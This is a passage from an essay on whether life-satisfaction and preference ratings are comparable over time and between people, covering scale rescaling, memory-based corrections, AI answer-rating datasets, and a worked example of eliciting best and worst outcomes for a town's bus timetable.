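| Latent level in year 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Latent level in year 2 | 60 | 50 |
| Top of the ladder in year 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Top of the ladder in year 2 | 96 | 80 |
| Rating in both years | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Year 1 as remembered in year 2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Under the rescaling explanation, the person remembers a level of 50 and places it on a ladder that now ends at 96, which gives 5.2. Under the treadmill explanation, the person remembers their year 1 income and thinks living on it now would put them at about 42, which is 5.2 on the unchanged ladder. The two people give identical answers to both questions, although only one feels better than before. Prati and Senik say that no study has definitively separated the two explanations, and they think both processes probably occur.

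The case for rescaling is stronger when the ladder measures something other than a feeling. New Zealand uses a lottery to allocate some visas to people from Tonga. Stillman and colleagues asked winners and losers to place themselves on a ladder from the poorest people to the rich. The winners who had migrated earned considerably more than the losers but placed themselves no higher. They also said they had been 0.75 steps lower when they lived in Tonga. Adaptation cannot explain this, because getting used to a higher income does not reduce it. The migrants were probably comparing themselves with richer people in New Zealand, which changed what they meant by "rich".

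Mark Fabian calls this kind of change *scale norming*. He argues that it can happen when people run out of room near the top of the scale. Someone who answers 8 may keep answering 8 as their life improves, because a 10 would mean that nothing could ever get better. *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox* (Harrison, 2025) describes another of Fabian's examples, in which people practise gratitude by comparing their lives with worse ones.

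### Using memories to measure the change

Health researchers have long used patients' memories to look for rescaling. In the *then-test*, which George Howard and colleagues developed in the late 1970s, patients rate their quality of life before a treatment. Afterwards they rate it again and re-rate how it was before. Suppose a patient answers 6 both before and after the treatment, but then re-rates the earlier period as a 4. The original ratings suggest no improvement, while the then-test suggests a gain of two steps.

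Van Leeuwen and colleagues used a similar comparison with people who had spinal cord injuries and found substantial rescaling. If patients lower their standards after an injury, their ratings can recover more than their lives do. But patients may also misremember. Someone who has been through a painful treatment may want to believe it helped, and so remember the time before it as worse than it was.

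In the table, the difference between the year 1 rating of 6.25 and the remembered 5.2 measures rescaling only if the person remembers the feeling correctly. Researchers must also assume how the ladder changed. If they assume the bottom stayed fixed, each step now covers 6.25 / 5.2 = 1.2 times as much as before. The year 2 rating is worth 6.25 × 1.2 = 7.5 on the year 1 ladder, which is correct, since 60 is three-quarters of 80. If they instead assume the top and bottom moved up by the same amount, the year 2 rating is worth 6.25 + 1.04 = 7.3.

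Prati and Senik calculate both versions, which they call "no shift" and "no stretch". They estimated the memory error by having 1,627 Americans rate their lives in January 2024 and, two weeks later, recall where they had stood. People remembered their lives as 0.12 steps worse than they had reported. If nobody's ladder changes in two weeks, the whole difference is memory error. Prati and Senik then assume that people underrate their past by the same 0.12 whether they look back two weeks or five years.

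Their evidence for this assumption is a British experiment in which 557 people recalled their monthly income. The average error was about the same for income one year ago as for two years ago. But income is a poor test, because people can work it out from their job or pay rises without remembering it. Someone who believes that life generally gets better may also expect more improvement over five years than over two weeks, and so underrate the more distant past by a larger amount.

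### American ratings from 1959 to 2008

Prati and Senik grouped the American surveys into ten five-year periods. People interviewed between 1959 and 1963 rated their lives 6.59 on average. People interviewed in the next period looked back and rated their lives in the earlier one 5.92 on average, or 6.04 after the memory correction. If the bottom of the ladder stayed fixed, each step had grown by a factor of 6.59 / 6.04, or about 9%. The average rating in the second period was 6.81, which would equal 7.43 on the original ladder. Prati and Senik repeated this calculation for each later period.

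By 2004–2008, the average rating was 7.11. That was equivalent to 17.2 on the original ladder if the bottom had stayed fixed, or 12.7 if the whole ladder had moved up. By these estimates, well-being rose to about two to two and a half times its original level, roughly in line with income.

Taken literally, both results are hard to believe. They put the average American of the mid-2000s well above the best possible life people imagined around 1960. In the second version, the worst possible life had also risen to 5.6 on the original ladder, not far below the average life rating in 1959–1963. Prati and Senik doubt that happiness more than doubled, and suggest that the truth lies between their corrected figures and the flat ratings.

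The result also depends heavily on memory, because the calculation adds any memory error again in each period. In the version where the whole ladder moves, each 0.1 of error lowers the final figure by 0.9. Based on the figures in Prati and Senik's tables, an average error of about 0.74 would remove the estimated shift. Well-being still increased with an error of 0.6, the largest they tried. An error of 0.74 would be about six times their two-week estimate, but people in a South African sample underrated their lives by 0.44 after only two weeks.

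Letting both ends of the ladder move independently gives an even higher figure, 18.5. Prati and Senik trust this version less because it also requires them to guess how widely memory errors vary between people. But it shows that their two main figures mark the limits of the true value only if the worst life people can imagine does not get worse when they feel better.

### The pandemic and the war in Ukraine

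The correction does not always raise ratings. The table shows its effect in three European countries. The figures use the 2022 scale for Germany, the 2016 scale for France and the 2018 scale for Ukraine.

| Country and years | Reported | Corrected, bottom fixed | Corrected, whole scale moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2019 to 2020 | 7.61 to 7.69 | 7.30 to 6.71 | 7.30 to 6.71 |
| France, 2019 to 2020 | 6.60 to 6.72 | 6.72 to 6.61 | 6.72 to 6.61 |
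| Ukraine, 2018 to 2023 | 4.66 to 4.67 | 4.66 to 3.26 | 4.66 to 2.66 |

Reported satisfaction rose slightly in Germany and France in the first year of the pandemic, although anxiety and depression increased by about 25% worldwide. After correction, satisfaction fell in both countries. Prati and Senik suggest that people expected less from life during lockdown, so the same rating stood for a lower level of satisfaction.

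The German result depends on the accuracy of people's memories, because the survey asked them in 2022 to rate each of the previous five years. The corrected figures are these remembered ratings plus 0.12. People who recalled the lockdowns may have assumed that they had been unhappy in 2020, whatever they had felt at the time.

The French data are better in one respect, because people were still living through the pandemic year when they compared it with the previous one. But they gave both years the same average rating, 6.72. The corrected fall comes entirely from the assumption that people underrate the past by 0.12. Even without that assumption, 2020 was unusual, since people in the other years said their lives had improved.

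The Ukrainian result is much larger than the assumed memory error. People interviewed in 2023, during the Russian invasion, rated their lives five years earlier at 6.56 on average, while people interviewed in 2018 rated their lives at 4.66. Prati and Senik estimate that the best possible life in 2023 corresponded to 7 or 8 on the 2018 ladder. A war could plausibly lower people's idea of the best life available to them, but it could also make them remember peacetime as happier than it was. The two surveys also interviewed different people.

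### Do the corrected ratings work better?

If the correction brings ratings closer to how people really feel, it should strengthen the link between ratings and life events. Prati and Senik tested this with 27,485 observations from a German panel survey in the 1980s. Events such as marriage and unemployment explained 1.1% of the variation in yearly changes in reported satisfaction, and 1.5% or 2.2% of the variation in the corrected changes, depending on the version of the correction. Among 990 people in a British online panel, the share explained rose from 2.8% to at least 10%.

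In the German data, the correction also reversed the apparent effect of having a child. Parents' reported satisfaction fell by 0.15 after a birth, but their corrected satisfaction rose by 0.20 if the bottom of the scale stayed fixed. In the other version, it rose by only 0.05, which could be due to chance. The reversal also depends on the assumed size of the memory error. When Prati and Senik doubled it to 0.24, neither version showed a clear effect, and when they raised it to 0.6, both showed a clear fall.

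The stronger link with life events is also weaker evidence for rescaling than it looks. A change in reported satisfaction compares answers from two interviews a year apart, while the corrected change, in the version where the whole scale moves, compares two answers from the same interview. Benjamin and colleagues found that how high people rate things overall varies from one occasion to the next, and comparing answers from one interview removes much of that variation. People may also use the events to work out their answers. Someone who has just married may assume they must have been less happy a year ago.

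Another result is harder to explain this way. An increase in corrected satisfaction predicted who would marry or have a child the following year better than an increase in reported satisfaction did. The correction therefore seems to capture something real about how people's lives are changing, but it cannot show whether their feelings adapted or their endpoints moved.

Prati and Senik also asked their 1,627 American respondents directly whether their ideas of the best and worst possible lives had changed over five years.

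| | Worst life is now lower | Worst life is unchanged | Worst life is now higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best life is now higher** | 18% | 15% | 9% |
| **Best life is unchanged** | 5% | 30% | 3% |
| **Best life is now lower** | 10% | 6% | 5% |

About 70% of people thought at least one end of the ladder had moved. Among those who reported a change, the most common answer was that the ladder had grown in both directions, which neither main version of the correction allows. But the question may have encouraged people to say that the top had risen. It gave the example of someone who once rated an income of $200,000 a 10 and now needs $250,000. Inflation between 2019 and 2024 could alone explain most of that increase.

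### How large is the movement?

Kaiser's 2022 paper, *Using Memories to Assess the Intrapersonal Comparability of Wellbeing Reports*, reached a more reassuring conclusion from British panel data. He used a question asking whether people were more satisfied, less satisfied or about as satisfied as a year earlier. Unemployment and widowhood had particularly strong effects on how people used the scale. These effects were usually in the same direction as the effects on satisfaction itself. But correcting for them generally did not change which life circumstances appeared to raise or lower satisfaction, or whether the results were statistically significant.

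This does not contradict the American results. A population-wide change in standards over 50 years could make average happiness look flat without much affecting a comparison between people who have and have not lost their jobs. Kaiser's question also records only the direction of a change, so it gives less information about size than a remembered rating does.

Other evidence suggests that rescaling is limited. In earlier work, Prati and Senik found that people recalled the pattern of their past satisfaction fairly accurately. If people had changed their scales, they would also have had to misremember their lives in a way that hid the change, which would be an odd coincidence. Harrison reports that studies with vignettes typically find modest rescaling, and that memory studies suggest it may affect around 10% of respondents. Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger found that life circumstances had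 similar effects on daily feelings and life satisfaction. They took this as a sign that there was little rescaling, because they expected rescaling to affect only life satisfaction.

Memory problems also weaken the evidence for rescaling. In a seminar abstract, Prati describes a British survey that asked more than 27,000 people over 12 years whether they were more or less satisfied than the year before. Their answers often conflicted with their yearly ratings. The satisfaction scale could not explain all of these conflicts, some of which came from errors of recall. In *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*, Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) used long interviews to study how people arrive at their ratings and whether ratings from different times are comparable.

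Harrison uses life events instead of memories. If the best possible life keeps improving while the worst stays the same, each step on the scale covers a larger difference in quality of life, so losing a job should lower people's ratings by fewer steps than it used to. In German data from 1991 to 2022, with about 650,000 observations, the average effect of five events, including unemployment and bereavement, fell by about 35%. If these events still hurt or help people as much as they did, each step now covers about 1.5 times as much as before (1 / 0.65).

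This is useful independent evidence for a stretch, though the method cannot detect a shift, because a shift does not change the size of an effect. The main difficulty is that the events themselves may matter less now, for example because unemployment may carry less stigma. Harrison adjusts for people's age and for how common each event is in their region and age group, but these adjustments cannot cover every way the experience of losing a job or a partner may have changed.

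### A preference record taken once

A planner who asks people for their best and worst outcomes only once will have an outdated record if the endpoints move. This may do little harm if everyone answers at the same time and everyone's range later grows by the same proportion. Each person's normalized gains and losses would shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of policies would stay the same.

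A changing range causes a problem when people answer at different times. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical lives, and each person's range grows from 80 latent units to 96. If the planner questions Ana before the change and Ben after it, a gain of 12 units counts as 12 / 80 = 0.15 for Ana and 12 / 96 = 0.125 for Ben, so Ana has 20% more influence only because she answered first.

Questioning everyone on the same day would fix this at first, but people's endpoints may then move at different rates. In Prati and Senik's surveys, older people were less likely to say that their scale had changed, and their estimated shifts were smaller. A record may therefore go out of date faster for a 25-year-old than for a 70-year-old. Kaiser's results suggest that a record could also go out of date faster after someone loses a job or a spouse.

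Asking people again after a major life event would not necessarily give the planner a better record. Someone questioned during a war may name a modest best outcome because they can't imagine anything better. If only the top of their scale has fallen, their narrower range gives them more weight. If both ends have fallen equally, their weight stays the same, but the planner can't tell which outcomes above their new top they would prefer in peacetime.

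The planner also needs to know why the answers changed. Suppose Ana first scores a house at 0.75 and later at 0.625. If the top of her scale has risen from 80 to 96, the house is still worth 60 latent units to her, and the planner could convert her new answers to the old scale. If she has instead come to care less about the house, the planner should replace the old score. The planner cannot distinguish these cases using only her two scores, and she may misremember how much she used to want the house.

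## Ratings of AI answers, and how best and worst outcomes could be elicited

AI developers also rely on ratings, and here too, two people who like an answer equally may rate it 70 and 50. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes a study from late 2023 in which people from 75 countries talked to 21 AI models. Each person wrote an opening message, received up to four answers and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show people the number.

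In 40 cases, several people happened to send the same message and get the same answer, and their highest and lowest scores differed by 35.4 points on average. For example, eight people wrote "hello", received "Hello! How can I assist you today?", and gave it scores from 21 to 100. In another 44 cases, one person rated identical answers, and the scores differed by only 5.8 points on average.

The second figure probably overstates how consistent individuals are. In nearly all of those 44 cases, two models gave the same answer to one message, so the person saw both answers side by side and could set the sliders to match. Someone who received the same greeting again a month later might rate it quite differently.

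The larger differences between people have at least two possible causes. Kirk and colleagues imagine one rater who always gives high scores and another who always gives low ones. The second rater may like the answers just as much but use lower numbers, in which case researchers should adjust the scores. Or the models may serve that person worse, in which case an adjustment would hide the problem. The data fit both explanations. For example, someone who rates the greeting 21 could be a harsh marker or could dislike stock phrases. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add a third possibility, that people have no real preference about a routine greeting but have to put the slider somewhere.

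When Kirk and colleagues standardized each person's scores, the ranking of the models barely changed. This is reassuring for averages over many people, but it doesn't show that one person's scores can be compared with another's.

The slider also doesn't measure how much is at stake. It rates how good an answer is for a particular question, so a perfect joke about cats and perfect advice about chest pain both score 100. A planner who treated each end of the slider as equally important for every question would give the joke as much weight as the advice.

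### The same people two years later

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants in September 2025. Each person talked with four versions of an AI model without knowing which was which. They then rated the conversations on the same slider, ranked them, and said how much they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription to each version, from $0 to $10. The table compares three of the versions with the fourth, a generic model.

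| Version | Difference in rating | Difference in weekly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the person's own earlier ratings as well as other people's | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Trained on everyone's earlier ratings | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Given a written description of the person | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

The averages agree well, but individual answers agree less closely. People ranked their highest-rated conversation first in 68.8% of trials, and their ratings and payments indicated the same favourite in 72.3%. A habit of using high or low numbers can't explain the mismatches, because it doesn't change which of a person's own scores is highest. Near-ties, carelessness or a change of mind are more likely causes.

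PRISM-X adds evidence about how closely a person's judgments agree when they are asked for in different ways. It does not separate taste from scale use, because people rated new conversations with new models rather than the answers they had rated in 2023.

### Scores for harmful content

Developers also ask people to score how harmful AI-generated content is. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested whether higher scores from different demographic groups correspond to more severe harm. In one dataset, members of the public scored AI-generated images and their prompts from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). Trained raters followed written guidelines to label the same items safe or unsafe.

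For each score from 0 to 4, the researchers calculated the share of items that the trained raters had called unsafe. If a group's scores track severity, this share should rise with every step. The researchers also measured how well each group's scores separated unsafe items from safe ones overall.

The shares rose least reliably for East Asian and Latinx raters. Among East Asian raters, for example, they did not rise consistently from 1 to 3. But both groups separated safe from unsafe items about as well as other groups, so the inconsistency was in the finer steps of the scale.

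When Mishra and colleagues instead used the judgement of the other members of the public as the reference, Black raters' scores now tracked severity least well on both measures. The researchers suggest that the majority may not see harm as historically marginalized groups do, while the trained raters' guidelines may cover those groups' perspectives better. In a second dataset of 107,620 online comments, raters aged 18 to 24 tracked the crowd's view of toxicity most closely, perhaps because they knew the slang.

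A low result could therefore mean that a group uses the scale less precisely, or that the reference leaves out harms the group can see. Researchers could check ratings of eyesight against an eye test, but they have no comparable test for how harmful an image is.

### Willingness to pay

Another way to measure how much people care is to ask what they would give up. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that developers need this information even when serving only one person's preferences. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error in one conversation, while model B has slightly better style in two others. If developers record only which answer is better, B wins 2 to 1.

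No analysis of those records can fix this. One person might care more about the medical conversation and another about the style of the other two, yet both would make the same three choices. Any method that uses only the choices must recommend the same model to both, so it will be wrong for one of them.

Whitfill and Slocum had five paid raters compare more than 25,000 pairs of answers and state the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The raters reported that stating this amount made each comparison take roughly 6–10% longer. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message, and the rater valued the improvement at 6.34. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family", and the rater valued the improvement at 0.13.

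The researchers also tested whether the stated payments could predict which of two simplified models a rater preferred overall. The models differed in only three conversations, so raters could compare them directly. A method that used the payments picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 tests, compared with 83% for a method that used only the choices. In the 48 tests where the two methods disagreed, the one that used the payments was right 92% of the time. Stated payments therefore seem to help show what matters more to a person.

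Comparing payments between people is harder, because a pound matters more to someone with less money. Suppose an improvement is worth 10 latent units to both Ana and Ben. An extra pound is worth 1 unit to Ana but 0.2 to Ben, who is richer. Ana would pay £10 and Ben £50, so a planner who added up payments would count Ben's preference five times as much as Ana's.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by their standard deviation. If Ben's wealth multiplied all his payments by five, this would remove its effect. But his payments would look the same if he were no richer than Ana and cared five times as much about everything on the list, and the division would remove that difference too. Range normalization has the same drawback. The problem doesn't affect the study's aim, since Whitfill and Slocum treat the data as evidence about a single developer's preferences, not as a way to combine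 different people's.

### Gambles between described lives

People can also show how much they care through the risks they would take, without money or a rating scale. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, tried this with 297 UK adults. They described five lives, A to E. Person A loves a well-paid job, spends a lot of time with family and friends, and does sport almost every day. Person C has a dull job and wishes for closer relationships. Person E is too ill to work or visit anyone, and is always lonely.

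Participants chose between having one life for certain and a medical gamble that would lead to either a better life or a worse one. The chance of the worse life started at 1 in 2. If they refused, it fell to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to one in a million. At the chance p where someone is indifferent:

utility of the certain life = p × utility of the worse life + (1 − p) × utility of the better life

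Four gambles linked all the outcomes in a chain. The first compared E with a gamble between D and death, the next compared D with a gamble between C and E, and so on up to A. The median answer to each gamble was to refuse a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome but accept a 1 in 5 chance. Cooper and colleagues estimate that people would be indifferent at a chance of about 0.32, which implies that the drop to the worse outcome counts about 2.2 times as much as the rise to the better one.

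The table shows the utilities this implies for a hypothetical person who gives the median answer every time. The last two columns differ only in which outcome is at the bottom of the range.

| Outcome | Median satisfaction rating | Utility if death is the worst outcome | Utility if life E is the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 8 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| C | 6 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
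| D | 4 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| E | 2 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Death | – | 0 | – |

The lives are two steps apart on the satisfaction scale, but the gaps in utility shrink towards the top. The gaps also depend on which outcome is chosen as the worst. A change from D to C is worth 0.12 of this person's range if the range includes death, but 0.26 if it stops at E, although the person's answers about C and D are the same in both cases.

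Participants also made similar choices in the role of policymaker, choosing between a policy that gave everyone the same life and one that made some people better off and others worse off. They did not know which group they would be in. Excluding gambles that involved death, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality in society. Most were more averse to inequality than to risk. Neither attitude was related to participants' politics.

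The two sets of choices therefore imply different utilities for the same lives. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.45. Cooper and colleagues estimate that total utility would be unchanged if everyone instead had a life satisfaction of 6.99, based on people's personal choices, or 6.53, based on their choices for society. A planner would have to decide which set of choices to use.

To add up the utilities, the researchers divided each person's utilities by the standard deviation of those utilities across the UK distribution of life satisfaction, which they describe as giving everyone equal voting power. This is a decision about fairness, and the gambles do not show that the people involved care equally.

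Eighty-three percent of participants completed all the personal and societal gambles, and 90% completed those that didn't involve death. Some of those who didn't finish disliked questions about death or found it hard to choose for other people. People may also treat very small risks as larger than they are. When Cooper and colleagues allowed for this, their estimates of aversion to risk and inequality fell, but they had to extrapolate because they found no measurements of how people weigh chances below 1%.

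### Naming a best and a worst outcome

None of these studies asked people to name their own best and worst outcomes from an AI system and then tested whether those endpoints were comparable, though such a study may exist elsewhere. PRISM and PRISM-X labelled the ends of the slider with the same words for everyone, Whitfill and Slocum used no endpoints, and Cooper and colleagues gave everyone the same set of lives. A procedure for eliciting personal endpoints therefore has to combine findings from different fields, and none of these studies tested that combination.

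Suppose a town wants an AI system to choose its bus timetable. The planner would first list the timetables the town could afford. A fixed list stops people's ranges from depending on how well they can imagine bliss or misery. Peitler and Schlag's axioms also support adding up normalized utilities over a fixed set of options.

But a list that covers only buses gives too much weight to people who hardly use them. Ana needs the bus to reach a hospital every week, while Ben usually drives, yet their ranges would count equally.

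The planner could widen the list to include much better and worse lives, so that the timetables covered only a small part of Ben's range, but the gambles would then be harder to judge. If two timetables differ by a thousandth of the distance between Ana's worst and best possible lives, measuring the difference directly requires her to consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of her worst life. People probably judge such small chances badly. A chain of gambles like Cooper and colleagues' would avoid some of them, but an error in one gamble would affect the utilities calculated from it.

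Each resident would then choose a best and a worst timetable and describe an ordinary week under each. Cantril's interviewers asked for similar descriptions, and without them a planner would not know what people had in mind. The questions should avoid pictures or words that suggest status, as the drawing of a ladder did in the British experiment. The descriptions would still not show how far apart Ana's two weeks are compared with Ben's. People who understood the method could also gain influence by misreporting their best and worst timetables.

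Kirk and colleagues give a reason for caution about having an AI system guess the answers from what it knows about each resident, even though this would be cheaper. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, play the part of each PRISM-X participant. When given that person's conversations, it picked their favourite of the four versions 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Newer models may do better. The participants also found it more acceptable for an AI system to adapt to preferences they had stated than to traits it had inferred, with average ratings of 74 and 52 out of 100.

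The planner should next check that people prefer the outcome they called best. Many people in the British experiment preferred a step below the top of the ladder, and the PRISM-X participants' highest rating often did not match their first choice. Ana could therefore choose between the timetable she called best and each of the others, assuming that nobody else would lose anything. If she chose another timetable, the planner would ask why before changing her endpoint.

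The planner may misread even a consistent answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check, even though someone else takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Two residents could likewise mean different things by the "best" timetable, if Ana thinks only of her own journeys and Ben thinks of the whole town.

Removing people who answer inconsistently would also have drawbacks. In an analysis of PRISM and another dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. In a decision about buses, it would also deny some residents a say, so asking them again in simpler words would be fairer.

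### Placing the other outcomes

Gambles between each person's best and worst timetables can show where the others fall in that range. The completion rates in Cooper and colleagues' study suggest that most people could answer questions about these gambles, especially since nobody would have to think about dying.

Ana would not use a number scale, so uneven steps and habits of giving high or widely spread numbers could not distort her answers, but her attitude to risk could. Someone who hates uncertainty would accept a mediocre timetable to avoid a small chance of the worst one, so the mediocre timetable would get a high score even if they thought it only slightly better than the worst. Comparing outcomes by rank might affect gambles as well as ratings, so the planner should show everyone the same list in a random order.

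It would be sensible to collect ordinary ratings too. If Ana's gambles and ratings rank two timetables differently, the planner could ask her about them again. If the order is the same but the distances differ, the planner could calculate the group's choice once with the gambles and once with the ratings.

### Adding a common reference

The steps so far give everyone a range from 0 to 1, but they don't show whose range is longer. Grey circles can't show this either, because they reveal only how people use numbers. To compare the ranges, the planner needs an outcome that matters equally to everyone.

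Suppose, for illustration, that one night without sleep is equally bad for Ana and Ben. Each starts with a 50% chance of their best timetable and a 50% chance of their worst. The planner asks how much the chance of the best would have to rise to make up for a sleepless night. Ana, who depends on the bus, says from 50% to 52%. Ben says from 50% to 70%. The night therefore costs 0.02 of Ana's range and 0.20 of Ben's, so Ana's range is ten times as long:

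length of a person's range = badness of the night / share of the range it costs

This question is better than asking people how important buses are to them, because the stated importance weights in Fischer's experiments did not change with the range. But it works only if the night is equally bad for both people. If Ben has insomnia and dreads another bad night, he will demand more compensation, and the planner will underestimate how much he cares about buses. Using several references, such as an hour of toothache or a day of extra work, would reveal some of these differences, because the references would give different estimates of the ratio. It would not reveal a tendency to mind everything more than other people do.

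A vignette about a whole life is even harder to use as the reference, because how good that life would be for the reader depends on what the reader values. In a survey about mobility, by contrast, a person who can walk 200 metres has the same level of mobility whoever reads the description. Person A in Cooper and colleagues' study adores sport and practises almost every day, which some people would enjoy and others would dislike.

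Suppose Ana loves sport, Ben dislikes it, and both use numbers in exactly the same way. They each imagine one of the described lives as their own, and Ana rates it 8 while Ben rates it 6. A vignette correction would treat Ben as a harsh rater and raise all his other ratings, even though that life really would be worse for him than for Ana.

Cooper and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling participants that the fictional people cared about career, relationships and fitness, and by telling them not to assume that these people shared their own preferences. This helps participants agree about how satisfied the fictional person is. But we then learn from Ben's rating how he uses the scale for somebody else, and little about how much he would care about having that life himself.

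Some participants in the pilot also rated a better life lower because they wanted challenge more than a "perfect life". The researchers discarded these answers as misunderstandings of what life satisfaction means, and in the main survey they told participants that all five lives were challenging enough to be interesting. Both choices are reasonable in a study of life satisfaction, but a planner who wants to know what people prefer needs to know that some of them want challenge.

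Narrow references such as pain or lost sleep are therefore more promising than whole lives, because fewer of a person's values affect how bad they are. Money is narrower still, but it brings back the problem of unequal wealth.

### Repeating the questions and recalculating the choice

The planner should repeat some of the questions after a couple of weeks, when few people's circumstances will have changed, to see how much the answers vary by chance. A later round, perhaps after a year, could then show whether people's preferences or endpoints had changed.

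PRISM-X gives some reason to expect stability. In 2023, participants wrote descriptions of how an AI system should behave. Two years later, 92% agreed that their own description still reflected their preferences, although the share using AI models every day had risen from 5% to 32%. People may have agreed partly because they were looking at their own words, and almost half edited their description, though usually only slightly. A general description of good behaviour may also be more stable than an idea of the best possible outcome, which the evidence on rescaling suggests can change.

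Repeating the reference question would help to interpret changes. If Ana now wants her chance to rise from 50% to 54% before she accepts a sleepless night, the night takes up twice as much of her range as before. Either the distance between her best and worst timetables has halved, or she now minds sleepless nights twice as much, perhaps because she has had a baby. A second reference, such as the toothache, could help to show which has happened.

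Finally, the planner should recalculate the group's choice under other plausible endpoints. Kirk and colleagues ran a similar check when they compared how well different AI models would suit a population. They first used each model's average rating, which assumes that people use the slider in the same way, and then used how often people chose each model, which avoids that assumption. The two measures gave broadly similar results.

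Suppose a new bus timetable would raise 60 residents by 0.10 of their range and lower 40 residents by 0.20. The gains total 6 and the losses total 8, so the old timetable wins if everyone's range counts equally. The new timetable wins if the ranges of the residents who gain are on average more than 8 / 6 = 1.33 times as long as those of the residents who lose.

Whether 1.33 is a large enough margin depends on who gains. If range length is unrelated to which timetable people prefer, the differences should largely average out within each group, and the old timetable is probably the right choice. But if the new timetable mainly helps people without cars, their ranges could easily be more than 1.33 times as long as other people's. The planner could roughly check this with the reference questions. If some references put the ratio above 1.33 and others put it below, the town should not present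 either timetable as the one its residents want more, and would have to decide openly how much weight to give each group.
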